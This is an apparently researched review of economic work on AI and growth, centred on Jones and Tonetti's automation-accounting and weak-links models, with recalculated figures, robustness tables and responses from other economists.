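Quarterly figures vary much more. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to FloorDaily's *Productivity Rose 0.3% in Q1* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on December 8, put third-quarter growth at 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020 and up from the 3.6 percent first announced. Productivity grew 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter, compared with an average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

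How much of this is due to AI depends on how fast productivity would have grown without it. If TFP would otherwise have kept growing at its 2007–19 rate of 0.6 percent, AI and other new factors together added 0.3 percentage points in 2025. If it would have grown at 0.9 percent, its average rate since 1987, they added nothing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not estimate how much of the growth came from AI.

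So far, the optimists have been right about overall productivity growth. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes a bet between the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon on whether US productivity growth would reach 1.8 percent a year during the 2020s. It has averaged 2.3 percent since the end of 2019. The timing makes it less clear that AI caused this growth, because TFP growth slowed in both 2024 and 2025 while businesses were adopting AI. AI could still have an effect later, since productivity can fall and then rise as firms reorganize around a new technology.

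The data on the division of income are also ambiguous. Labour's share of output fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Automation would lower labour's share, but so would wider profit margins, and profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent over the year.

Comparing industries would be a better test than watching the national total. The OECD projections imply that AI will eventually add a few percentage points more to annual growth in finance, software and professional services than in construction or farming. A gap of that size should be visible in industry data within a few years. Economists would need to compare each industry with its own earlier growth, because software was improving faster than construction long before language models.

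## Jones and Tonetti: what past automation contributed

Acemoglu's forecast depends on a guess about how much each newly automated task will save. Jones and Tonetti instead study how much automation has already contributed to US productivity growth. They estimate that if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its total factor productivity (TFP) growth through 2023. This estimate relies on an unusual measure of automation, a history that ChatGPT compiled.

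The figures below come from the draft of March 29, 2026, whose title page carries the warning "the numbers may change". A newer version came out on November 23 as *Past Automation and Future AI*. Jones went on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic on June 30, between the two versions, according to a note in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his 2026 essay.

### Tasks that people or machines can do

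As in the model by Aghion and colleagues, output combines a fixed set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution σ below one, here 0.3. In that earlier model, the productivity of workers and machines at a given task never changed. Jones and Tonetti let it change, separately for each task:

output of a task = M × capital used + H × labour used

M is what one unit of capital produces at the task, and H is what one unit of labour produces. A third term, Z, multiplies the output of the whole economy and covers every other influence on TFP, such as better product quality or workers moving out of badly run firms.

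In the model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, but tasks are complements. For example, a tractor can replace a ploughman, but more ploughing can't make up for an unharvested crop. Firms give each task to whichever does it more cheaply, so they use machines when machine productivity at the task (M) divided by the cost of capital exceeds human productivity (H) divided by the wage. A better computer raises M at the tasks computers do but doesn't change H, even if the people working alongside it earn more as a result.

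In Jones and Tonetti's model, the list of tasks never grows because inventions are treated as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

### Why the switch itself adds nothing

Suppose a firm pays a clerk $100 a week to run its payroll, and a machine that could do the work costs $120 a week but is getting cheaper. The firm switches when the machine's cost falls to $100, so it saves nothing at first. If the machine then improves 3.6 percent a year faster than clerks do, ten years later it does the work for about $70 when a clerk would still cost $100.

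Jones and Tonetti prove that this holds for the whole economy. As long as costs change smoothly, switching tasks from people to machines adds exactly zero to TFP growth at the moment of the switch. Growth comes from what happens within tasks:

growth of TFP = growth of Z + growth of H + s_K × (growth of M − growth of H)

Here s_K is capital's share of income, and the growth rates of M and H are averages over the tasks that machines and people actually do. The first two terms are the baseline growth the economy would have if machines improved only as fast as people. The last term is the extra growth from machines improving faster, weighted by s_K.

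How much growth to credit to automation therefore depends partly on how its contribution is defined. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much new firms contribute. Apple and Google added little in their first year, but if we count everything that firms founded since 1900 have done, new firms account for nearly all growth. Likewise, a study that compares a factory with robots to one without them measures all the improvement in robots since the factory bought them.

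The zero result doesn't apply to a machine that is already much cheaper than a worker when it is introduced. Acemoglu's 27 percent saving in labour costs is a gain of this kind, and language models may produce many more. In the historical estimates, such a gain would still be counted as part of automation's contribution, but as faster improvement in machines.

### Separating machines from people

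National accounts don't contain M or H, so Jones and Tonetti write output as F(BK, CL), the form Aghion and colleagues used, but B and C now include all technology. They can calculate C from labour's share of income and output per worker alone, and it grew 2.3 percent a year in private business. B must then have fallen by 1.0 percent a year to match TFP growth of 1.2 percent.

Automation lowers B in the earlier model too, so B can fall even as machines improve. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, also found a trade-off between capital productivity and labour productivity, and suggested that tasks moving between capital and labour might explain it.

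Let x be the automation rate, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If those tasks use as much labour as the average human task, then

growth of C = growth of Z + growth of H + x/(1−σ)

Jones and Tonetti measure x at 1.7 percent. With σ at 0.3, automation accounts for 2.4 points of the growth in C, which leaves −0.1 points for Z and H together. Subtracting this −0.1 baseline from TFP growth and dividing by capital's share of 0.35 gives machines' lead over people, 3.6 points a year before rounding.

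Jones and Tonetti assume only that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average human task, so the baseline is at most −0.1 and the machines' lead is at least 3.6.

Their argument for the assumption is Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard. Humans' ability to walk and see evolved over millions of years, but they never evolved to play chess. When tasks are complements, firms need all of them, so they put a lot of labour into the ones people do badly. Machines should take over those tasks first. *AI and Scale* (2026) gives another reason to expect this pattern. Training an AI system is a fixed cost, so automation is most profitable where there is a lot of the same work to do. In the paper's model of computer vision, scale explains about 63 percent of the variation between tasks in AI's comparative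 advantage.

Still, some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as running a lift, which took little skill before it was automated. If newly automated tasks used only half as much labour as the average human task, automation would account for 1.2 points of the growth in C instead of 2.4, and the machines' lead would almost disappear. Researchers could test this with old payroll and occupation records, and Jones and Tonetti say they would welcome such work.

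### Asking ChatGPT for the automated share

No statistical agency records what fraction of tasks machines perform. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search industry histories for this information, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead.

Jones and Tonetti first asked the model to list 100 to 150 tasks essential to each sector. Every task had to exist both in 1950 and today, and people had to be able to do it, at least in principle. They then asked what percentage of each task machines performed in given years, usually ten years apart. They told the model to use reputable industry-specific sources and to avoid theoretical papers on growth. The automated share f is the simple average of these percentages across the list.

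For private business, f rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The human share therefore fell from 67 to 19 percent in 73 years, an average decline of 1.7 percent a year.

Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". In their January draft, they described it as the key weak link in the results, and in slides from the same month they mention Google's Gemini as a second source. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to estimate its margin of error, but the March draft has no such estimate. In that draft's prompt about car making, they also ask for the fraction of "farms" that had automated each task, wording apparently left over from the agricultural version.

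A bigger problem is that nobody knows where one task ends and the next begins. Suppose ChatGPT's list for private business has 100 tasks and omits 50 that people still do entirely by hand. Including them would lower f to 22 percent in 1950 and 54 percent in 2023, and the automation rate would fall from 1.7 to 0.7 percent a year. Such omissions are plausible because industry histories cover machines more thoroughly than ordinary human work.

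The requirement that every task exist in 1950 has a similar effect. If people have kept acquiring new tasks, as Acemoglu and Restrepo argue, the human share of all tasks has shrunk more slowly than the human share of a 1950 list. Jones and Tonetti respond that repairing a computer is only a new way of doing old work. That is consistent within their model, but it makes x even harder to check against anything observable.

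### Results by industry

The figures cover 1950 to 2023 for private business, 1950 to 2021 for agriculture, and 1987 to 2017 for the other industries. All columns except the last are in percent or percentage points per year.

| Sector | TFP growth | Automation rate x | Baseline (Z and H), at most | Machines' lead over people, at least | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
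| Private business | 1.2 | 1.7 | −0.1 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 12.8 | 4.2 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7 | 2.4 | −0.5 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 50% |

In every sector, machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did. Outside agriculture and computers, the baseline is close to zero or negative. This is less surprising given that the official TFP figures already exclude the effect of more schooling, and H measures what people can do without machines. For example, a graduate today is probably not much faster at inverting a matrix by hand than a graduate in 1950 was.

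In computers, the baseline may be as high as 9 points a year, so automation's share of growth, as estimated by this method, is smallest in that industry. Z could include improvements in the product itself, such as faster chips, which can occur without automating any more steps in production.

### Stopping automation in 1950

The last column assumes that firms kept the 1950 division of tasks while machines and people went on improving at their actual rates. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, making those tasks cheap and shrinking capital's share of income through the cost disease. By 2023 that share would have been close to zero instead of 42 percent, so further improvement in machines would have added almost nothing to growth.

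The growth lost each year equals the difference between the two capital shares, multiplied by the machines' lead. This loss averages 1.0 of the actual 1.2 percentage points of growth a year. TFP in 2023 was about 2.4 times its 1950 level, and without further automation it would have been about 12 percent above that level.

The 87 percent figure depends on when the freeze starts. Capital's share takes decades to shrink, so a freeze in 2000 would have caused a much smaller loss by 2023. This is the main reason the loss is larger for private business than for the industries where the freeze begins in 1987. Balsinde (2026) puts automation's contribution at "around half" in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February. Estimates of zero, half and 87 percent are all defensible if they come with a definition of automation.

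The calculation also assumes that the freeze would not have changed what inventors worked on. But companies that could not automate new tasks would have had less reason to improve machines and more reason to make people productive at the work they still did. The result therefore measures how much past growth came through automation, not how fast an economy without automation would have grown.

### What happens if the automation rate is wrong

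Jones and Tonetti repeat their calculations with different values of σ, and once with the automation rate set to half of ChatGPT's figure. These are the results for private business.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, x halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, at most | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead, at least | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

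A loss of 134 percent means TFP would have fallen without automation. At σ = 0.5, measured automation accounts for more growth than occurred, so something else must have been getting worse by at least 0.9 percent a year.

The result weakens most in the last column, where halving the automation lowers the minimum estimate of the machines' lead from 3.6 points to 0.1. The paper leaves the lost growth blank, but its other numbers imply that a lead of 0.1 points would have reduced growth by only about 0.035 points a year, or 3 percent of TFP growth, even if capital's share had fallen to zero at once. Automation could still have contributed far more, since 3 percent is only a minimum, but the method would no longer be evidence that it did.

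Software does even worse, while the other four sectors do somewhat better. With x halved, the floor ranges from −1.0 in software to 2.2 in retail, so no sector reaches 3 points. The draft's discussion of these checks includes the 57 percent figure but not the results for a halved automation rate, which are in the table. Lowering σ from 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's main case in January, to 0.3 made the headline number more believable but the result more fragile. With σ = 0.5, at least 45 percent of growth was lost even when x was halved.

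An error of that size in x is plausible, since fifty missing tasks would be enough to cause it. In 2024, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu also reached a different conclusion about the machines, using another method. They inferred the automated share from industry accounts by assuming that automation and better machines were the only sources of productivity growth. In manufacturing, they found that machines' productivity at already automated tasks had barely grown since 1960. Automation is also central to growth in their approach, but it contributes through the spread of machines to new tasks rather than through the later improvement that Jones and Tonetti emphasize.

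### Evidence on σ

The robustness table shows why the value of σ matters, but the estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite measure substitution between capital and labour. These estimates are only upper limits on σ because they also include the effect of firms shifting tasks to machines. A survey by Gechert and colleagues reports a mean of 0.3, Young reports a range of 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval report a range of 0.5 to 0.7.

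If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.3, the elasticity between tasks, σ, must be lower than 0.3, and automation's measured contribution moves towards the 57 percent column. If the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.7, σ could be 0.5 or more. Estimates from short periods should be closer to σ because firms have had little time to automate, but they do not show how large the remaining gap is.

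Young's trade-off between capital and labour productivity is good evidence for the mechanism, because a model with automation and complementary tasks predicts it and the statistical work behind it did not involve ChatGPT. But it has the same limitation, because it doesn't distinguish a low σ with a lot of automation from a higher σ with less.

Direct estimates of how easily AI replaces workers would not settle how strongly tasks complement each other either. In *AI and Scale*, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI starts above one and falls below it as automation spreads, because it depends on which tasks remain. AI could therefore be an excellent substitute for a firm's staff today even if the tasks themselves are strong complements.

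Jones and Tonetti's accounting puts some limit on σ. If people did not get worse at their work and the other sources of TFP did not deteriorate, x/(1−σ) cannot exceed the 2.3 percent growth of C. With x at 1.7 percent, σ can be at most about 0.26, slightly below the value they use. At σ = 0.75, which the January draft also tried, the baseline would have had to fall by more than 4 percent a year for seven decades. But if the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's figure, a σ of 0.6 fits the same data without deterioration. A better count of automated tasks would therefore narrow the range for σ as well.

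## Jones and Tonetti: how weak links slow future growth

In the second half of their paper, Jones and Tonetti estimate how much more automation should raise growth. They find that the gains over the next few decades could be small, even if automation produced most of the productivity growth since 1950, because the tasks people still do hold back the rest. They start with simple cases where some tasks become free overnight, then simulate an economy in which research gradually automates both production and itself. Figures without a date come from their March 2026 draft.

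### Making some tasks free

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. If AI made everything that software does today infinitely productive, GDP would rise by 0.9 percent at σ = 0.3, 2 percent at σ = 0.5, and only 6 percent even at σ = 0.75. These figures come from the formula for free tasks, (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), with a cost share s of 0.02.

The second case covers all cognitive work, defined as anything a remote worker with a computer could do. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labour, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of that pays for cognitive work, so s is one-third. At σ = 0.3, output rises by a factor of 1.5^(0.3/0.7), a gain of 19 percent (the draft prints 18). At σ = 0.5 the gain is 50 percent, and at σ = 0.75 output more than triples. Conversable Economist describes the 19 percent as the gain from replacing half of all economic inputs, but it is the gain when s is one-third.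 If s were one-half, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 35 percent.

In these examples, the displaced workers stay idle. If every accountant and programmer could move to the remaining physical tasks with no loss of productivity, the exponent would rise to 1/(1−σ) and the gain from free cognitive work would be 78 percent instead of 19 percent. Few accountants would be as productive working as electricians, so the gain is likely somewhere in between.

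In a third case, machines become infinitely good at 95 percent of equally weighted tasks and can never do the other 5 percent. The draft puts the gain at 20^(0.3/0.7), or 3.6-fold, but this again assumes workers stay in their current tasks. In the long run, they would all move to the last 5 percent. Machines already do 81 percent of tasks by ChatGPT's count, and if people are equally good at every task, going from there to 95 percent with unlimited machines would raise output about 8.5-fold. This one-time gain equals a little over a century of growth at 2 percent a year.

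### How output, ideas and machines feed one another

The dynamic model adds a standard idea production function, Ȧ = R^λ A^φ, to the task model that Jones and Tonetti used to study past growth. Research R receives a fixed fraction of output.

Ideas make both machines and people more productive. Number the tasks from 0 to 1, starting with those that suit machines best. Then

machine productivity at task i = A^θ_M × e(i)

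human productivity at every task = A^θ_H

The function e(i) measures how easy task i is for machines, and it falls as tasks get harder. As ideas accumulate, machines improve faster than people, so firms automate more tasks. Output rises, and some of the extra output funds research, which produces more ideas. Jones and Tonetti call this loop the flywheel. Part of the extra output also becomes new capital.

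Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1 and φ at −2, close to the estimates from US data, so the returns to research r are one-third. Population grows 1 percent a year, investment is 20 percent of output, and σ is 0.3. Human productivity grows 0.5 percent a year at first, which they chose "via introspection". Machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people in one version of the model, matching their estimate for private business, and 9.5 points faster in the other, matching the computer industry.

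Research in this model uses the same mix of goods and services as everything else, so whatever limits the production of meals and haircuts limits research to the same degree. This assumption makes the model much simpler, and it matters for several of the objections below.

### Three long-run futures

Long-run growth depends on the tasks that are hardest to automate. If machines can never do the last 3 percent of tasks, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero, all of it goes to the people who do those tasks, and growth slows to the rate at which people improve. In the model, that rate is only 0.2 percent a year, because slower economic growth also slows the growth of research. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that could stay human for decades, including running a kindergarten class and calming a patient with dementia at night.

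If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes, as in the model by Aghion and colleagues. In a February talk, Jones and Tonetti estimated that in this case income would become infinite in about two centuries if automation continued at its past pace.

The baseline lies between these two. People always have some tasks left, but their share of tasks shrinks towards zero. Capital's share of income settles at around 36 percent. Growth can settle at a steady rate or explode, depending on how strongly output, ideas and automation reinforce one another.

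In the simulation based on private business, the three futures look almost the same for the next 75 years, so an economist could not tell from growth in 2060 which one was coming. People still do 19 percent of tasks, and at the historical automation rate of 1.7 percent a year, it would take more than a century for that share to fall to 3 percent. Until then, it makes little difference whether the last 3 percent can be automated.

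### If AI continues past patterns

In the private-business simulation, growth in income per person rises from 2.0 percent a year in 2020 to 2.5 percent in 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth.

Jones and Tonetti attribute the acceleration to the flywheel, but their numbers suggest that it mostly comes from another assumption. To match history, Z, the term for every other source of TFP, has to fall by 0.6 percent a year at the start of the simulation. Total TFP growth is then

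−0.6 + 0.5 + 0.37 × 3.6 = 1.2 percent a year

where 0.37 is capital's share of income. Capital per person grows 2 percent a year and adds another 0.7 points, so income per person grows about 2 percent. With 1 percent population growth, research spending grows 3 percent a year. Since r is one-third, that is just enough to keep ideas growing at their initial rate of 1 percent. If nothing else changed, growth would stay near 2 percent for decades.

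The draft assumes, in a footnote and without giving a reason, that the 0.6 percent annual decline slowly fades to zero. Removing the decline raises TFP growth to 1.8 percent and, once capital catches up, income growth to 2.9 percent. Research spending then grows faster than 3 percent a year, which starts the flywheel. The forecast of a slow acceleration therefore depends on the end of a decline that has continued since 1950. The size of that decline depends on the guess that people improve by 0.5 percent a year.

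Without the fade, the simulation would look like the "business as usual" scenario that Charles Jones describes in his talks. Perhaps electricity, engines and computers each only kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same.

### If every machine improves like a computer

The second simulation applies the computer industry's rate of machine improvement to the whole economy. Growth is 4.2 percent a year at the start, 6.1 percent in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. A feedback loop between research and output drives this acceleration. Research spending grows more than 5 percent a year from the beginning, so the production of ideas speeds up immediately.

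The simulation starts in 2020, but US labour productivity has grown about 2.2 percent a year since 2019, so the economy has not followed the simulated path. The result is better read as infinite income arriving almost 40 years after machines of every kind start to improve as fast as computers did. If that started in 2026, infinite income would arrive in the mid-2060s.

The published numbers have changed several times. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a July response to the paper and to a talk by Charles Jones, reports a σ of 0.2 instead of 0.3, and growth of 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario. Jones's slides from May give the same 13 percent for that scenario, labeled "Moore's Law everywhere".

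| Version | Income above trend, 2040 | Income above trend, 2060 | Growth in 2040 if all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January draft | 4% | 19% | not given |
| March draft | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| May slides | 4% | 15% | 13.0% |

The first scenario has stayed fairly stable through these revisions, but the second has become considerably faster. In the second scenario, income in 2050 is 7.4 times its trend level in the March draft and 23.5 times in the May slides.

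### The threshold for an explosion

In the baseline future, where the human share of tasks shrinks but never reaches zero, one number determines whether growth explodes:

Φ = r × [θ_H + (s*/(1−s*)) × θ_M]

Here s* is capital's long-run share of income. The expression in brackets is the percentage rise in output per person from one percent more ideas. Better human productivity raises output directly. Better machines raise it in proportion to capital's share, and the extra output pays for more capital, which raises output again. Multiplying by r gives the further rise in ideas when that output pays for research. If Φ is above one, each trip around the loop is larger than the last and growth explodes. If Φ is below one, growth settles at

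long-run growth = Φ/(1−Φ) × population growth

The March draft reports a Φ of 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. A value of 0.95 implies long-run growth of 19 percent a year rather than an explosion, and the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly.

The draft is inconsistent about one of the numbers behind the 0.95. Capital's long-run share is s* = 1/(μ(1−σ)), where μ measures how steeply machine productivity falls towards the hardest tasks. The draft gives μ as 3.46 and a related parameter, μ₀, as 3.93. A μ of 3.46 makes s* 0.41, but the draft prints 0.36. With s* at 0.41, Φ would be 1.13 for private business, so growth would explode even if AI only continued past patterns.

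The two parameters are probably swapped in the draft. With μ at 3.93, the formulas give the printed values of 0.36, 0.95 and 2.06. They also give a capital share of about 37 percent when machines do 81 percent of tasks, which matches the paper's chart, whereas the parameters as printed give about 42 percent. So 0.95 is most likely the intended value. The difference between the two versions is small, but it is enough to move the model across the threshold.

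| Change to the private-business version | Φ | Long-run growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 19% a year |
| μ as printed | 1.13 | explosive |
| 1−φ = 3.1 instead of 3 | 0.92 | 12% a year |
| 1−φ = 2.8 instead of 3 | 1.02 | explosive |
| σ = 0.5 instead of 0.3 | 1.3 | explosive |
| Automation rate halved | 0.57 | 1.3% a year |

The last two rows use the draft's approximation, in which Φ is the sum of the growth rate of H and x/(1−σ), divided by the growth rate of output, where H is human productivity at a task and x is the automation rate. No one can measure 1−φ accurately enough to choose between 2.8 and 3.1, and the automation rate comes from ChatGPT, so the model can't predict whether growth will eventually explode. Jones and Tonetti themselves had Φ above one in January. Their forecasts for 2040 and 2060 are much less sensitive to these inputs because the economy takes a long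 time to respond.

Φ also explains most of the delay in the computer version. Weak links slow growth in this model by keeping Φ low, and they add little delay beyond that. A rule of thumb in the draft's appendix gives 23 years until the explosion, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the increase to 40 years to weak links. But the rule assumes that growth rises with output to the power Φ−1, while the model's research equation implies a power of 1−1/Φ. With that correction and 1 percent population growth, the rule gives about 38 years.

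### Does everything need every task?

Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed because, when tasks are complements, each added task is another weak link and could easily lower output. They also tried a version in which people invent new goods that need new tasks. They say it made many of the same predictions and was far more complicated, but they report no results from it.

New tasks could raise or lower growth. If new human work halved the automation rate, long-run growth would drop to 1.3 percent. New goods could raise growth if they need little human work and people like them enough to buy them instead of older goods that need a lot of it.

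The more serious problem is that the model uses a single list of tasks for the whole economy. With σ below one, every task on the list is essential to all output. If machines could never run a kindergarten, that would eventually limit the supply of steel, robots and research in the model. Bayesian Investor objects that even if some human tasks remain, industrial expansion will not need them. Restrepo makes the same point by distinguishing bottleneck work from supplementary work.

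The model is more convincing about living standards than about the flywheel. People want child care as well as steel, so the cost disease slows measured growth however fast the steel industry expands. But the flywheel depends only on the tasks involved in research and building machines. If those are easier to automate than the average task, research could accelerate while much of the economy still depended on human workers. Jones and Tonetti rule this out by assuming that research uses the same mix of tasks as everything else. Davidson and colleagues drop that assumption. According to Bazzichi and colleagues' summary, they find that a growth singularity remains possible despite bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough.

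### Firms that reorganize around the bottleneck

A firm that automates part of a job usually changes the rest of the job too. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies this with Kremer's model, which multiplies the qualities of all the tasks together. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a cook, who must follow every step of a recipe.

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time between tasks, so automating one task leaves more time for the others. They call this the focus mechanism. Suppose a job has four tasks, the quality of each equals the fraction of the day the worker spends on it, and the value of the output is the four qualities multiplied together. If the worker spends a quarter of the day on each task, the value is (1/4)⁴, or 0.0039. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, 0.25, the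 worker can spend a third of the day on each of the other three. The value is then 0.25 × (1/3)³, or 0.0093, which is 2.4 times as high. A machine slightly less than half as good as the worker would still raise the value.

This is a good reason to distrust the 19 percent estimate for free cognitive work, which assumes that nobody changes what they do. It is a weaker objection to the simulations, in which workers move to the remaining tasks when machines take one over. The model therefore already includes an economy-wide version of the focus mechanism.

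The simulations leave out sudden jumps. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may need to automate several tasks together, even if machines improve smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result from the order of steps in a workflow. Suppose AI saves 8 minutes on each of three consecutive steps, but a person needs 10 minutes to check its work before continuing. Automating one step loses 2 minutes, while automating all three with a single check at the end saves 14. A firm might see no benefit from better AI for years and then a large one, once the AI is reliable enough to do the whole chain.

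Jones and Tonetti's result that switching to a machine adds nothing to productivity would then no longer hold, because firms that wait until they can automate a whole chain may save a lot at once. Automation rates from past decades would also be unreliable for predicting the years after AI passes such a threshold. Neither paper estimates how much those jumps would affect the economy.

Reorganization also affects wages. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, labour income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks people keep become more valuable. They conclude that indices of exposure to AI, which add up tasks one by one, overstate how many workers AI will displace. Charles Jones gives the example of radiologists, for whom reading scans is only part of the job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are more of them now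 than there were then, and they earn more. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, since a self-driving car does all of a driver's tasks.

### Removing many weak links at once

Jones and Tonetti's data cover decades in which engineers built a separate machine for each kind of work. An AI that can learn almost any task might remove many weak links within a few years. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general labour by about 2030 and economic growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He argues that once people are no longer the weak links, the elasticity of substitution between tasks stops mattering, and limits such as energy constrain growth instead.

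The post also says, roughly correctly, that these assumptions would produce similar growth in Jones and Tonetti's own model. Suppose that in 2030 robots could do every human task for the same cost as a person. Output would then depend only on the number and quality of machines. With investment at 20 percent of output, depreciation at 5 percent and capital worth two and a half years of output, the stock of machines would grow 3 percent a year at first.

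| How fast machines improve | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| As in private business, 4.1% a year | 7% | 11% |
| As in computers, 10% a year | 13% | 26% |

Any acceleration in research would add to this, so 30 percent could be reached in the second row but not in the first, even though robots do all the work there. Bayesian Investor attributes almost all of the disagreement with Jones to when general-purpose robots arrive, but how fast machines improve afterwards matters about as much.

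The date is hard to judge. Bayesian Investor relies partly on the evaluator METR's finding that AI can complete increasingly long tasks. Those tasks are mostly software, but Bayesian Investor expects the trend to extend to physical work. According to the post, robots now mainly need more computing power, more data and ordinary hardware engineering. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after vehicles completed the US defence agency DARPA's 2005 desert race. Driving took a long time partly because engineers had to solve it as a separate problem. A robot that transfers what it learns between tasks might avoid that source of delay, but it would still need factories, safety approval and buyers.

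Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model this kind of transfer. Firms collect data as they produce, and data from one task can improve machines at others. They prove that under some conditions the economy can eventually automate every task, even when tasks are complements. With capital accumulation, growth explodes while wages stagnate in the long run. Automating the last tasks is still slow, because the human share of tasks falls as a power of time. If it fell in inverse proportion to time, for example, and took 20 years to go from 20 to 10 percent, it would take another 40 to reach 5. General learning can therefore remove the permanent ceiling without removing all the weak links at once.

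Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests several other changes to Jones and Tonetti's model. One is to let inventors concentrate on the bottlenecks. In the model, each new idea improves machines by the same percentage at every task, whereas real firms gain most from improving their most expensive tasks. But inventors had that incentive in the past too, so the historical automation rate already reflects it. The objection matters only if AI makes it easier to aim research at a particular bottleneck.

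Coey also proposes adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI. In the equations, a digital worker is a kind of capital, so adding one changes the forecast only if it can do tasks that other machines cannot. The suggestion that AI could change the idea production function is a more serious objection. AI might raise φ by helping scientists recombine earlier work, or raise λ by helping them avoid duplicating one another's efforts. Since Φ is 0.95, raising λ by about 5 percent would be enough to make growth explosive in the long run.

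*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey, found that experts disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. This finding fits a dispute about weak links better than it fits Bayesian Investor's explanation. The two explanations are compatible if some experts imagine capable AI without capable robots.

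### Slow benefits and fast harms

In his essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and he thinks a 30-year transition leaves time to prepare. Some of the benefits may not appear in GDP. Conversable Economist suggests that extra years of healthy life from AI-driven medical research could matter more to people than faster growth.

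Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but could speed up the risks, because raising output requires improving nearly every link in a chain, while one broken link can do great damage. An AI that is superhuman at software engineering could add little to GDP and still help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In his February slides, Jones says it is easy to justify spending a third of one percent of US GDP, about $100 billion a year, on making AI safe.

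## Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek: feedback between sectors

Davidson and colleagues give software research, chip research, other research and ordinary production separate shares of automated work, whereas Jones and Tonetti use one list of tasks for the whole economy. Progress in each sector can speed up the others. If tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution σ of one, growth explodes once AI does 13 percent of the work people now do in every sector. If σ is below one, growth can keep accelerating only if AI also takes over the remaining work fast enough.

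### Three simple feedback loops

The simplest case is AI software that improves itself. Let S measure how much research a fixed set of chips can do with the software. Suppose AI does a fraction f of software research and a fixed number of people do the rest. With σ at one, research effort is proportional to S^f, so the idea production function becomes, up to a constant,

Ṡ = S^(λf+φ)

The growth rate keeps rising if λf + φ > 1, which is equivalent to r × f > 1 because r = λ/(1−φ). A one percent improvement in software adds f percent to research effort, which eventually improves software by another r × f percent. If AI does all the research and r is 1.3, each round of improvement is 30 percent larger than the one before. If r is 0.825, each round is smaller, and an initial gain of one percent eventually adds up to 5.7 percent.

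Two technologies can grow explosively together even if neither could alone. Suppose better software helps only chip designers and better chips help only software researchers. If one percent better software eventually makes chips 3 percent better, and one percent better chips eventually make software 0.5 percent better, then a one percent gain in software leads to a further 1.5 percent gain. Explosive growth requires the product of the two effects, here 3 × 0.5, to exceed one.

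The third loop runs through investment, as in Aghion and colleagues' condition for partial automation. Better technology raises output, which pays for more research machines. Without AI, this loop is very weak. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, an early set of slides on the model, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) set α, capital's share of income, at 0.4, the exponent on machines in the idea production function at 0.1, and 1−φ at 3.4. With these values, a one percent improvement in technology leads to a further improvement of only 0.05 percent.

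The slides also give a general rule for any number of technologies and kinds of capital. Each has its own growth equation, and the exponents in these equations form a matrix. The system reaches infinity in finite time if the matrix has an eigenvalue above one, which means some combination of technologies and capital can keep raising its own growth rate.

### The explosion condition

In the full model, AI labour is the product of three things: the quality of the software, the number of chips and the quality of each chip. A fixed fraction of output pays for the chips. Growth explodes if

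f_Y + r_S f_S + r_H f_H + r_A f_A/(1−α) > 1

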